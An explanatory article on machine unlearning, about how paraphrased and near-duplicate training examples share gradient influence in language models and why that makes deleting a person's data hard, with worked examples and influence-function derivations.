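# How paraphrased and near-duplicate training examples share influence in a model and complicate data deletion

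## Training examples, near-copies and deletion requests

A language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its parameters, usually billions of numbers, which a training procedure sets using a large collection of example texts called the training set. Large training sets tend to repeat some of their content, whether exactly, with a few words changed, or in paraphrase. Similar examples tend to change the parameters in similar ways, so if a developer removes one and retrains the model, most of their combined effect may remain.

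Near-copies become a practical problem when someone, such as a patient or a novelist, asks a developer to remove an item from a model. The developer can find and delete that item without knowing that several reworded versions remain elsewhere in the training data. Near-copies also complicate even the basic definitions of machine unlearning, the research field that looks for ways to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model.

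### How examples change a model

Training proceeds by small corrections. The procedure takes a batch of texts and computes for each one a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts it. For a text $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ (words or pieces of words), the usual loss is

$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to the next token. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The procedure then computes the gradient, which tells how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

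$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} \nabla \ell(x;\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $B$ is the batch and $\eta$ is the step size. A full training run takes many such steps. A step leaves no record of which text caused it, and the next batch changes the same parameters again.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining uses very large amounts of general text and produces a model that continues documents. Fine-tuning trains that model further, usually on far fewer texts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, named George W. Bush and then continued with what looks like scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had been fine-tuned, answered in two sentences and stopped.

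Alignment data are the fine-tuning examples that steer a model towards the behaviour its developers want. They include demonstrations, which are prompts with a good answer, and preference pairs, which are prompts with two answers and a record of which one a judge preferred. In the standard pipeline described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers first fine-tune a model on demonstrations, then train a second model (the reward model) to predict people's preferences, and finally adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. A text in a preference pair can therefore influence the final model through the reward model's scores, and a deletion has to remove that influence too.

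### One record and its copies

Suppose that a fine-tuning set contains four sentences about an invented person in an invented town.

| Label | Text | Relation to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wilma Tarrant, 47, a bus driver in Norwick, stopped driving in March 2023 after doctors diagnosed epilepsy. | the record itself |
| A′ | Wilma Tarrant, a bus driver in Norwick, stopped driving in March 2023 after her doctors diagnosed epilepsy. | near-duplicate |
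| B | Epilepsy is the reason Wilma Tarrant has not driven a bus in Norwick since March 2023. | paraphrase |
| C | Norwick's buses lost a driver in March 2023, when Wilma Tarrant learned that she had epilepsy and gave up the job. | paraphrase |

An exact copy of A would match it character for character. A near-duplicate, which some papers call a "fuzzy duplicate", shares most of its wording with another text. For example, A′ keeps sixteen of A's seventeen words. A paraphrase says the same thing in different words, and neither B nor C shares more than three consecutive words with A. A semantic duplicate is any text with the same meaning as another, including paraphrases and translations. A cluster is an example together with its exact copies, near-duplicates and paraphrases in the training set, so A, A′, B and C form a cluster. Their content differs slightly because only A gives Tarrant's age.

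The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data that has a separate filter for each kind of copy. It hashes the cleaned-up text to find exact copies, measures the overlap of short character sequences to find near-duplicates, and compares embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together) to find semantic duplicates. Filtering also requires a definition of what counts as one example. For demonstrations, the toolkit hashes the prompt and answer together, so sentence A under two different prompts counts as two different examples, although every word about Tarrant is the same.

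Other authors define duplicates differently to suit their own purposes. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the problem. That definition suits programming exercises, but for a sentence about a bus driver's health, the better test is whether two texts state the same facts.

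### Where the clusters come from

Developers create some clusters of similar examples on purpose. Good fine-tuning data are expensive, so a team may enlarge its set by having a model reword existing examples or write new ones to a pattern. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the Ling family of large language models, reports that the developers' synthetic data were partly redundant, especially the code-related data, with similar patterns of response recurring. The developers removed roughly the most similar 10 to 20 percent and saw no harm to the model's core abilities. One would expect this if the examples in a cluster have much the same effect on training, but the team was assessing general abilities, not recall of particular facts.

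Preference data also multiply examples, because one answer can appear in many comparisons. Lambert describes a practice in which people rank four to nine answers to a single prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. These pairs are highly correlated, and they made a reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely and judged new ones less accurately. If one of the nine answers contains sentence A, anyone deleting that sentence must deal with eight pairs, in addition to any paraphrases.

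Users also add a lot of repetition. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that researchers use for fine-tuning. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) removed near-duplicates from its 478,498 English conversations, which left 384,336, about a fifth fewer. Many of the discarded conversations came from prompt templates with small changes in the input, and one template appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations.

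Duplicate and near-duplicate prompts also appear on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, and de-duplication removed 20.14 percent of the prompts on average. Of the December prompts, 7.3 percent reappeared word for word in January, or 9 percent counting very similar ones. These prompts can also end up in training data. The same study fine-tuned models on mixtures with up to 70 percent Arena data.

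Merging public datasets then brings these repeats together. *Breaking the Block* (2025) combined WildChat with several other instruction collections, treated overlap as inevitable, and filtered out texts that shared long word sequences. The longest sequence A′ shares with A is eleven words, so such a filter would catch A′ only if its threshold were low enough, and it would miss B and C.

Alignment data also provides direct evidence. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped 10,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and found many that resemble each other. Their groups follow topics, so two samples in a group may share a subject without saying the same thing. Spiesberger and colleagues applied a stricter test to the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish it. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least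 one semantic duplicate in that data, and the demonstration and preference sets both contained some. Neither study counted clusters of personal records, and how common those are in fine-tuning data is unknown.

The examples in Tarrant's cluster could easily come from different sources. A might be a case note her employer's staff wrote, A′ the same note filed again a week later with a small edit, B a rewording that a developer's model generated to enlarge the training set, and C a sentence from the local newspaper.

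### Influence as a counterfactual

To ask what A did to the model is to ask how the model would differ if training had left A out. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, survey the ways of making this precise. The simplest compares two training runs. Let $D$ be the training set, $\theta_D$ the parameters that come from training on it, and $y$ a test text such as "Wilma Tarrant has epilepsy". The influence of A on $y$ is then

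$$I(A, y) = \ell(y;\theta_{D \setminus A}) - \ell(y;\theta_D),$$

where $D \setminus A$ is the training set without A. A positive value means that A made the sentence about epilepsy more probable. This is the leave-one-out effect. Putting a whole set of examples in the place of A gives the group effect.

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the leave-one-out effect depends on the training algorithm, the random seed and the rest of the training set. For near-copies, the rest of the training set matters most. With A′, B and C still in the set, a model trained without A may assign "epilepsy" almost as high a probability as before, so the leave-one-out effect of A is close to zero. The same may hold for each of the other three. Yet the group effect of all four can be large, because without them the model has no source for the fact. A near-zero leave-one-out effect is therefore poor evidence that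 the model learned nothing from a record.

### Three things a requester may want

Once somebody has found A in the dataset, the developer can easily delete its row, and no later training run will use it. The existing model doesn't change. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that nobody can find the parameters that hold one example and clear them, as they could delete a row from a database. The developer can instead train a new model on the dataset without that row.

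Whether to go to that expense depends on what the requester is after, and a request to "delete my data" may mean at least three things. The requester may want

1. the model as it would be had training never used this record;
2. a model that does not know the content;
3. a model that does not output the content.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that only the first should be called machine unlearning. In their definition, the requester names a forget set $F$, the examples to remove, and the rest of the training data $D$ is the retain set $D \setminus F$. Because training involves chance, the definition compares distributions of models. Unlearning succeeds if the distribution of models it produces matches the distribution produced by training on the retain set alone, exactly or within a stated tolerance. Exact deletion achieves this by retraining all or part of the model, while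 approximate unlearning edits the trained model and tries to come close.

Other authors divide the field in two. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* distinguishes removal from output suppression, and *SoK* (2025), a survey, similarly separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim to suppress it. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) contrasts removing the influence of particular datapoints with stopping a model from generating content about a concept. These two-way divisions tend to obscure the second aim, not knowing. When the data contains near-copies, that aim needs to be treated separately, as the options for Tarrant's record show.

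| What the developer does | As if training had never used A | Does not know of the epilepsy | Does not output it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes A from the dataset, keeps the model | no | no | no |
| Retrains without A | yes | no: A′, B and C remain | no |
| Retrains without all four | goes further than that | yes, if no other copy exists | usually, but it may guess |
| Keeps the model, filters its answers | no | no | usually |

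Retraining without A satisfies the first aim completely. The new model has probably lost Tarrant's age, which only A contained, and still has her diagnosis. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with this structure. The researchers invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them, each in a different style. All five documents covered the same 60 professors, and each also covered 12 of its own. The researchers fine-tuned one eight-billion-parameter model on all five documents and another, from the same starting point, on all but the first. They scored both models by how far their answers overlapped with the correct ones. On facts found only in the first document, the model trained on everything scored 83.8 and the other scored 5.2. On the shared facts, they scored 98.6 and 98.3. Each shared fact still appeared in four other documents, so the result does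 not show how much a single remaining paraphrase would preserve, but the experiment closely matches a cluster like Tarrant's.

Yoon and colleagues don't consider this outcome a failure, because a correctly unlearned model should still be able to provide information that also appears in data the developer may keep. That position is sensible when the requester is a publisher with rights in one article but no claim on the facts in it. Tarrant would be unlikely to accept it, because her concern is the diagnosis, whichever of the four sentences the model learned it from.

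Retraining without the whole cluster serves her better, but it involves a different counterfactual. The resulting model is the one that would exist if training had used none of the four sentences, including the newspaper's, which the newspaper never asked anyone to delete. Retraining this way also depends on a search that finds B and C. Even a model with no trace of the cluster might produce the diagnosis. Bogen and colleagues describe how a user can supply details about a person in the prompt and have the model infer that person's state of health from what it learned about similar people. If told that a bus driver had to stop driving overnight on medical advice, a model might well suggest epilepsy.

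The third aim takes the least work to pursue, since a developer can train the model to refuse questions about Tarrant or place a filter between the model and the user. It is also the easiest to mistake for the first. Many evaluations count low overlap with the original answer as successful forgetting, but Yoon and colleagues object that a blanket refusal can bring the overlap close to zero, while a properly retrained model would still answer in part. A filter leaves the parameters unchanged, so anyone who obtains the model without the filter also obtains the diagnosis. A filter must also be able to recognise what it blocks, as Bogen and colleagues illustrate with the comic-book hero Spiderman. One that reliably stops sentences A, A′, B and C must therefore hold, in some form, the information that Wilma Tarrant has epilepsy.

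## Why similar examples change a model in similar ways

In the DUSK experiment, a model trained without one of the five documents still learned the facts that document shared with the others. This happens because a training update on one text changes parameters that the model also uses for every other text. The size of the effect on another text depends mainly on how closely the two texts' gradients agree.

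### One training step and its side effects

Suppose that training takes a single step on one text $x$. The parameters then change by $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(x;\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla\ell(x;\theta)$ the gradient of the loss on $x$. Let $x'$ be a second text, which the step didn't use. For a small change in the parameters, the loss on $x'$ changes by roughly its own gradient multiplied by that change:

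$$\ell(x';\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \ell(x';\theta_{\text{old}}) + \nabla\ell(x';\theta_{\text{old}})\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

Putting the step on $x$ in place of the last bracket gives

$$\ell(x';\theta_{\text{old}}) - \ell(x';\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell(x';\theta_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla\ell(x;\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

The left side is the fall in the loss on $x'$. On the right, each gradient is a list with one number per parameter, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A parameter adds to this total if moving it in one direction lowers the loss on both texts, and subtracts from it if the move that lowers one loss raises the other. The approximation's error shrinks with the square of the step size.

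The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a positive inner product means learning $x$ also improves the model's prediction of $x'$, and a negative one means learning $x$ worsens it. A sentence that blamed failing eyesight for the end of Wilma Tarrant's driving career could have a partly negative effect on the model's prediction of sentence A. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so a training step that makes "eyesight" more likely in that context makes "epilepsy" less likely.

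Direct preference optimization trains a model on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Each training step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down, and the downward push also lowers the probability of the rejected answer's paraphrases, to the extent that their gradients agree. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) track such side effects step by step and suggest that they may explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with facts from the answer to another. They also describe a "squeezing effect", in which running direct preference optimization for too long makes even the desired answers less likely.

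*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested the approximation on a network of about 240,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. For 100 test images, the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. That network is very small by today's standards, and the paper's derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Developers of language models mostly use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The formula then needs adjusting to give some parameters more weight than others, but the first-order reasoning still holds for small steps.

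Real training averages the gradients over a batch, so each text in a batch of $b$ contributes its inner product divided by $b$. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the simpler picture of one text per step unrealistic. In pretraining, one text's share of a batch can be tiny. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports that swapping one 194-token passage into a pretraining batch changed the length of the batch's gradient by about 0.1 percent, whether the passage was fluent prose or random characters.

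### What cosine similarity adds

The inner product mixes how strongly each text changes the model with whether the changes agree. Writing $g$ and $g'$ for the two gradients separates them:

$$g\cdot g' = \|g\|\,\|g'\|\cos(g,g').$$

The lengths $\|g\|$ and $\|g'\|$ measure the gradients' strength. The cosine measures how well their directions agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Gradient lengths vary a lot between examples, and one very long gradient could otherwise hide how well the directions match, so *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares gradients by cosine.

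*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) defines two inputs as similar for a network if a parameter change that alters the output for one must also alter the output for the other. The paper uses gradients of the network's output instead of its loss, because the loss also depends on the training label, which may be wrong. For deletion, the loss gradient is more useful because it determines how training changed the parameters.

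### Five texts and one deletion

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains sentence A and four paraphrases of it, including B and C. Every gradient has length 1, the step size is 0.1, and each paraphrase's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with A's. Training takes one step on each text.

The step on A lowers the loss on A by $0.1 \times 1 = 0.10$. Each paraphrase lowers it by $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$, and the four together by 0.24. The total drop is 0.34. If the developer deletes A and trains again, 0.24 of that remains, or about 71 percent. With $k$ paraphrases at cosine $c$, the surviving share is $kc/(1+kc)$:

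| Cosine with A | 1 paraphrase | 4 paraphrases | 20 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 44% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 71% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 78% | 95% |

Even weakly similar texts preserve most of the effect if there are enough of them. This matters for fine-tuning sets built from templates, where one pattern may appear thousands of times.

The calculation treats the gradients as fixed, but they change during training. For a single next token, the gradient is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the actual token, multiplied by how the model's outputs depend on its parameters. The gap shrinks as the model learns. Once "epilepsy" has a probability near one in the right context, another sentence about Tarrant's epilepsy changes the model very little, so the gains from the five texts don't simply add up. If A is missing, the gap is wider when training reaches the paraphrases,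 so they make part of the change that A would have made. The 71 percent figure is therefore probably too low for the diagnosis. The DUSK results are consistent with this, since leaving out the first document hardly changed the models' score on the shared facts.

The 71 percent figure is much too high for Tarrant's age. A sentence's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the inner product of two sentences' gradients is a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each sentence. A cosine of 0.6 for the whole sentence can combine strong agreement on the illness with none on "47", which no paraphrase contains.

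The second factor, how outputs depend on parameters, seems to change less during fine-tuning. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracks the neural tangent kernel, a table of inner products between output gradients for pairs of inputs. The table's overall size changed during fine-tuning, but its pattern hardly did, and the cosine similarity between the later and original tables could exceed 0.99. Two examples with similar output gradients at the start of fine-tuning are therefore likely to have similar ones at the end. Pretraining is different because it starts before the model has learned any language.

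### Where the agreement comes from

Charpiat and colleagues' analysis also helps to explain why two differently worded texts should have similar gradients in the first place. A neural network consists of units, each of which takes a weighted combination of other units' activations. The gradient for one weight is the activation that passes through it, multiplied by the sensitivity of the output to the unit that receives it. The inner product of two gradients is therefore

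$$\sum_i \lambda_i(x,x')\,a_i(x)\,a_i(x'),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, and $\lambda_i$ is large when the output depends on that unit's connections in the same way for both inputs. Gradients agree when the two inputs activate the same units and the output relies on those units in the same way.

This form holds for networks that use each weight once. Language models apply the same weights at every position in a text, so only the sums over positions need to match. Differences in word order should therefore matter less. Although A ends with "epilepsy" and B begins with it, both occurrences contribute to the gradients of the same weights.

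So A and B will have similar gradients if the model has units that respond to what they have in common, such as a driver losing a job for medical reasons. If its units mostly respond to particular words, the gradients will have little in common beyond the effects of "Norwick", "Tarrant" and the date. Some evidence suggests that larger models respond more to meaning. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compares the internal representations of Gemma models of several sizes, and the larger ones separated paraphrases from unrelated pairs more clearly. The gap widened because unrelated pairs became less similar. Paraphrases also became slightly less similar, perhaps because larger models also detect finer differences in wording. These results measure only activations, which are half of what determines the gradient.

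### Measuring gradients of altered texts

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, measured the gradients themselves. They took 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a collection of educational web pages from which its makers had already removed duplicates, and cut each one to at most 2,000 tokens. They then made six altered versions of every document:

- one with each character replaced at random with probability 0.05;
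- one with each word deleted with probability 0.05;
- one with every other character capitalised;
- machine translations into Chinese, French and German.

For each model, they computed the gradient over all parameters for the original and for each altered version, then took the cosine between the original's gradient and each altered version's. They used random pairs of unrelated English documents as the baseline. They also reported the AUC, which is how often an altered version was closer to its original than an unrelated document was. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the altered version was always closer.

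In the smaller and weaker models, several kinds of altered text were no closer to their originals than unrelated English documents were, and some were further away. Gradients in these models mostly reflected surface features such as language or capitalization. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer. The same change happened within a single training run, where the AUC began near 0.5 and then rose. Larger models reached any given AUC in fewer steps.

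An older paper, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), supports the same conclusion using a different method. It estimates the influence of English training passages on a model's response to the same query in English, Korean and Turkish. In a model with 810 million parameters, the English passages had almost no influence on the responses to the Korean and Turkish queries. This cross-language influence grew with model size, up to 52 billion parameters.

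None of Kazdan and colleagues' six alterations is a paraphrase. Garbled characters and missing words leave most of the original wording in place, while a translation replaces nearly all of it but keeps every fact in the same order. An English paraphrase is probably at least as close to its original as a Chinese translation, since it shares the language and usually some words. This is an inference, and it may not hold for loose rewordings like C, which opens with the bus service and mentions Tarrant late.

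Hinterleitner and colleagues tested paraphrases of fine-tuning data. They had GPT-4o-mini reword 988 prompts and answers from LIMA, a small set of demonstrations, and computed gradients in a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the originals. They then compared each paraphrase with five candidates that had similar vocabulary, one of which was its original. The original's gradient had the highest cosine similarity to the paraphrase's 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In most of the failures they examined, GPT-4o-mini had carried out an instruction in the prompt instead of rewording it.

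The result is not decisive, because the paraphrases follow their originals closely ("The question is relatively broad" became "The inquiry is quite extensive"), so the right candidate probably shared more words with the paraphrase than the other four did. A ranking also doesn't show how large the cosines were, and the surviving share depends on their size. When the researchers kept the reworded prompt but let the model write its own answer, accuracy fell to 21.8 percent, close to chance. Two examples that ask the same question therefore need not train the model in the same direction. In demonstration data, the answers are usually much longer than the prompts, so their content plausibly determines most of the gradient.

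### The shared-meaning fraction

Kazdan and colleagues give a simple model of why gradients agree. They split the gradient of a text $x$ with meaning $z$ into three parts:

$$g(x;\theta) = \mu(\theta) + \delta_z(\theta) + \xi_x(\theta).$$

The first part, $\mu$, is the average gradient over all texts. The second, $\delta_z$, is shared by every text with the meaning $z$. The third, $\xi_x$, is specific to this wording. For sentence A, $\mu$ might improve the model's English in general, $\delta_z$ would teach it about Tarrant's illness and job, and $\xi_x$ would make A's exact sequence of words more likely.

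The shared-meaning fraction is the share of the gradient that comes from meaning once the average has been subtracted:

$$\rho(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_z\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|g-\mu\|^2}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts, and $s$ is the model's scale, meaning its size and amount of training. A fraction of 0 means two paraphrases have no more in common than two unrelated texts, and a fraction of 1 means wording makes no difference. If the wording parts of different texts are unrelated, the expected cosine between two paraphrases, after subtracting $\mu$ from both, is about $\rho(s)$. That assumption fails for near-duplicates such as A and A′, because their wording parts overlap too, so their cosine should be higher than $\rho(s)$.

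The experiments compared whole gradients without subtracting the average, so they support a rising fraction only indirectly, and the paper gives no measured value for that fraction. In the worked example, part of the plain cosine of 0.6 may come from $\mu$, which thousands of unrelated texts also supply. Deleting all five sentences about Tarrant would leave that part of the learning in place, but she would have no reason to object because it isn't specific to her.

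### How many independent examples a cluster contains

From the same model, Kazdan and colleagues derive an effective sample size, the number of unrelated examples that would provide as much variety as a given set. Take $n$ texts, subtract the average gradient from each, and average what is left. If the texts are unrelated, the remainders point in different directions and largely cancel, so the squared length of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If some texts share a meaning, their meaning parts don't cancel, and the average stays longer. Comparing the two cases gives

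$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho(s)\,(n-1)/K_{\text{eff}}}.$$

The effective number of distinct meanings, $K_{\text{eff}}$, is one divided by the probability that two texts drawn at random have the same meaning. It equals 1 for a cluster with a single meaning.

Take five texts with one meaning and, for illustration, a shared-meaning fraction of 0.6. Then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{5}{1+0.6\times 4} = \frac{5}{3.4} \approx 1.5.$$

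The five texts provide about as much variety as 1.47 unrelated ones. Deleting one lowers that number to $4/2.8 \approx 1.43$, a loss of around 3 percent. Adding more paraphrases also makes little difference, because the number can never exceed $1/0.6$, or about 1.67. Five exact copies, for which the fraction is effectively 1, count as one example.

A cluster with a low effective sample size can still have a strong effect. The five texts add little new information after the first, but they push the model in the shared direction five times. This repetition is wasteful when training a good model on a fixed budget, and it means that anyone trying to remove the diagnosis has five sources to find. Garima and colleagues count such clusters as a weakness of influence scores based on removing one example at a time.

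### Near neighbours in a large collection

Kazdan and colleagues converted about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup into embeddings, drew samples of between 10,000 and 100 million, and measured the cosine similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour in the sample. Larger samples naturally contain closer neighbours. Up to about a million documents, the gap between neighbours (one minus the cosine) shrank slowly, following a power law. Beyond 10 million, it shrank much faster than under the power law. The filters that removed duplicates from this collection had evidently left many texts with similar content.

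When the test was repeated on Recycling-the-Web, a set of 44 million documents written by a language model, the results departed from the power law at about a tenth of the size seen in the earlier test. The same may happen with fine-tuning sets that contain model-written text, although this test used pretraining documents.

However, embeddings are an imperfect guide to how examples change a model in training. *GradientSpace* (2025) reports that embedding similarity poorly predicted gradient similarity for 500 pairs of sentences in Llama 2-7B. The test used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The neighbour counts therefore show that large collections contain many texts on nearly the same matter, but they can't show in how many of those pairs one text would have much the same effect on the model if a developer deleted the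 other.

Kazdan and colleagues' training runs don't settle this either. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn, with repetition, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Compared with training on fresh text, drawing from a small pool barely affected the smallest models but raised loss more as models got larger. Every repeat was an exact copy, because the team lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates. They describe exact copies as a worst-case substitute. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues found in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that loss on new text was worst at an intermediate number of repeats, so adding more exact copies doesn't always do more harm. Both sets of experiments measured general performance, and neither removed a text to test what the model retained.

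### Why "duplicate" depends on the model

Kazdan and colleagues define duplicates by their effect on training. Two texts are $\varepsilon$-effective duplicates for a model if the cosine between their gradients is at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. Whether two texts count as duplicates can therefore depend on the model, unlike with a filter that compares characters or words. In the worked example, the paraphrases' gradients have a cosine of 0.6 with A's, so the paraphrases count as duplicates of A at a tolerance of 0.4 but not at 0.1.

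The definition refers to a model with particular parameters, so whether two examples count as similar can change while the dataset stays the same. A small model might treat A and its German translation as unrelated texts, and deleting A would then remove most of what it had learned from the pair. A larger model, or the same one after more training, might learn the diagnosis from either text. Word-for-word recall is a partial exception, because it depends mostly on copies that share the wording.

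A developer therefore can't make one list of the texts that belong with A and use it for every model. A search that compares gradients in a small model could miss paraphrases that a larger model, trained on the same files, would learn from almost as readily as from A.

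## Measuring influence when an example has near-copies

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of sentence A takes far more than two training runs, because random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, can easily change a model more than one text does. For a leave-one-out check on GPT2-small, *LoRIF* (2026) describes using 50 random seeds and, for each seed, training one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models that each omit a different sequence. Testing 50 examples therefore took 2,550 runs.

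Doing that for every example in a large fine-tuning set is infeasible, so researchers mostly estimate influence from an existing model. These estimates have their own errors, and near-copies make some of those errors much larger.

### Influence functions

Influence functions came into machine learning from the robust statistics of the 1970s. The idea is to reduce A's weight in training very slightly, work out how the trained parameters would respond, and extrapolate to removing A altogether. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, set out the derivation. For $N$ training examples, let

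$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\in D}\ell(x;\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(A;\theta)\right].$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the trained model $\theta_D$. At $\varepsilon = -1/N$ the extra term cancels A's own term, which leaves the model trained without A.

As $\varepsilon$ changes, the minimum of the whole expression moves, but the gradient there is always zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives how fast the parameters move, $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(A;\theta_D)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In directions where the loss curves sharply, the parameters need to move only a little to bring the gradient back to zero.

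Two approximations follow. The first treats that speed as constant all the way from $0$ to $-1/N$:

$$\theta_{D\setminus A}-\theta_D \approx \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(A;\theta_D).$$

The second treats the loss on the test text $y$ as a straight line over this shift:

$$I(A,y) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\ell(y;\theta_D)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(A;\theta_D).$$

Apart from $H^{-1}$ and the scaling, this is the inner product of gradients that governs a single training step.

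Large networks need further approximations. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that $H$ is invertible, but neither is generally true for large networks. $H$ also has an entry for every pair of parameters, which is far too many to store. Heo and colleagues replace $H$ with a matrix that never has negative curvature, add a small constant to make it invertible, and ignore curvature between different layers. EK-FAC, a widely used method of this kind, also simplifies the curvature within each layer.

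To score a group of examples, the formula replaces A's gradient with the sum of the group's gradients, so the group's score is the sum of its members' scores. This additivity comes from the formula's approximations and doesn't hold when the model is retrained without the examples. Adding the scores of A and A′ assumes that removing A′ has the same effect whether or not A is still in the training set, which is wrong for near-copies.

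### Five copies of one example

A model with a single parameter shows how wrong. Suppose that $m$ identical examples pull $\theta$ towards 1, while a penalty of strength $\lambda$ pulls it towards 0. Training minimises

$$m(\theta-1)^2+\lambda\theta^2.$$

Setting the derivative, $2m(\theta-1)+2\lambda\theta$, to zero gives $\hat\theta = m/(m+\lambda)$. With $m=5$ and $\lambda=1$, the fit is $5/6$, or 0.833. The table shows the results of removing the copies one by one and retraining each time.

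| Copies left | Fit | Drop from the last removal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.833 | |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The leave-one-out effect of each copy is 0.033, and the group effect of all five is 0.833. Even when computed exactly, the five leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.167, a fifth of the group effect, so estimating each one more accurately wouldn't help much. If the copies are removed one at a time, the last removal has fifteen times the effect of the first, although the copies are identical.

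Influence functions do slightly worse. At the fit, the gradient of one copy's loss is $2(0.833-1)=-0.333$, and the second derivative of the whole objective is $2(m+\lambda)=12$. The predicted shift from removing one copy is $-0.333/12=-0.028$, and five such scores add up to $-0.139$. In general each score has size $\lambda/(m+\lambda)^2$, so the true group effect exceeds the sum of the scores by a factor of

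$$\frac{m/(m+\lambda)}{m\lambda/(m+\lambda)^2}=\frac{m+\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is 6 here.

The factor is the ratio between the curvature before the removal, $2(m+\lambda)$, and the curvature after it, $2\lambda$. The copies supply most of the curvature, so removing them lowers it from 12 to 2, the penalty's contribution. Influence functions still divide by 12, but dividing the summed gradient of $-1.667$ by 2 gives the correct shift, $-0.833$.

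Adding copies can even lower the summed score. An example with no copies has a score of 0.25 and a true effect of 0.5. It ranks above the cluster of five by summed score, even though the cluster's true effect is larger. With 100 copies, the scores add up to about 0.01, while the true effect is 0.99. For paraphrases in a real training set, summed scores should understate the true effect by a smaller factor, because paraphrases aren't identical and other texts also constrain the parameters.

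### Early tests on groups

Given this example, summed scores did surprisingly well for groups when Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested them in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. The tests used logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single best fit. From each of five datasets, including hospital records, spam emails and handwritten digits, the team built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training examples. They chose most groups so that the members had something in common, such as a shared feature value or similar gradients. They then retrained the model without each group.

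Predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 means that both put the groups in the same order. The predicted sizes were much less accurate. They were usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on the test example.

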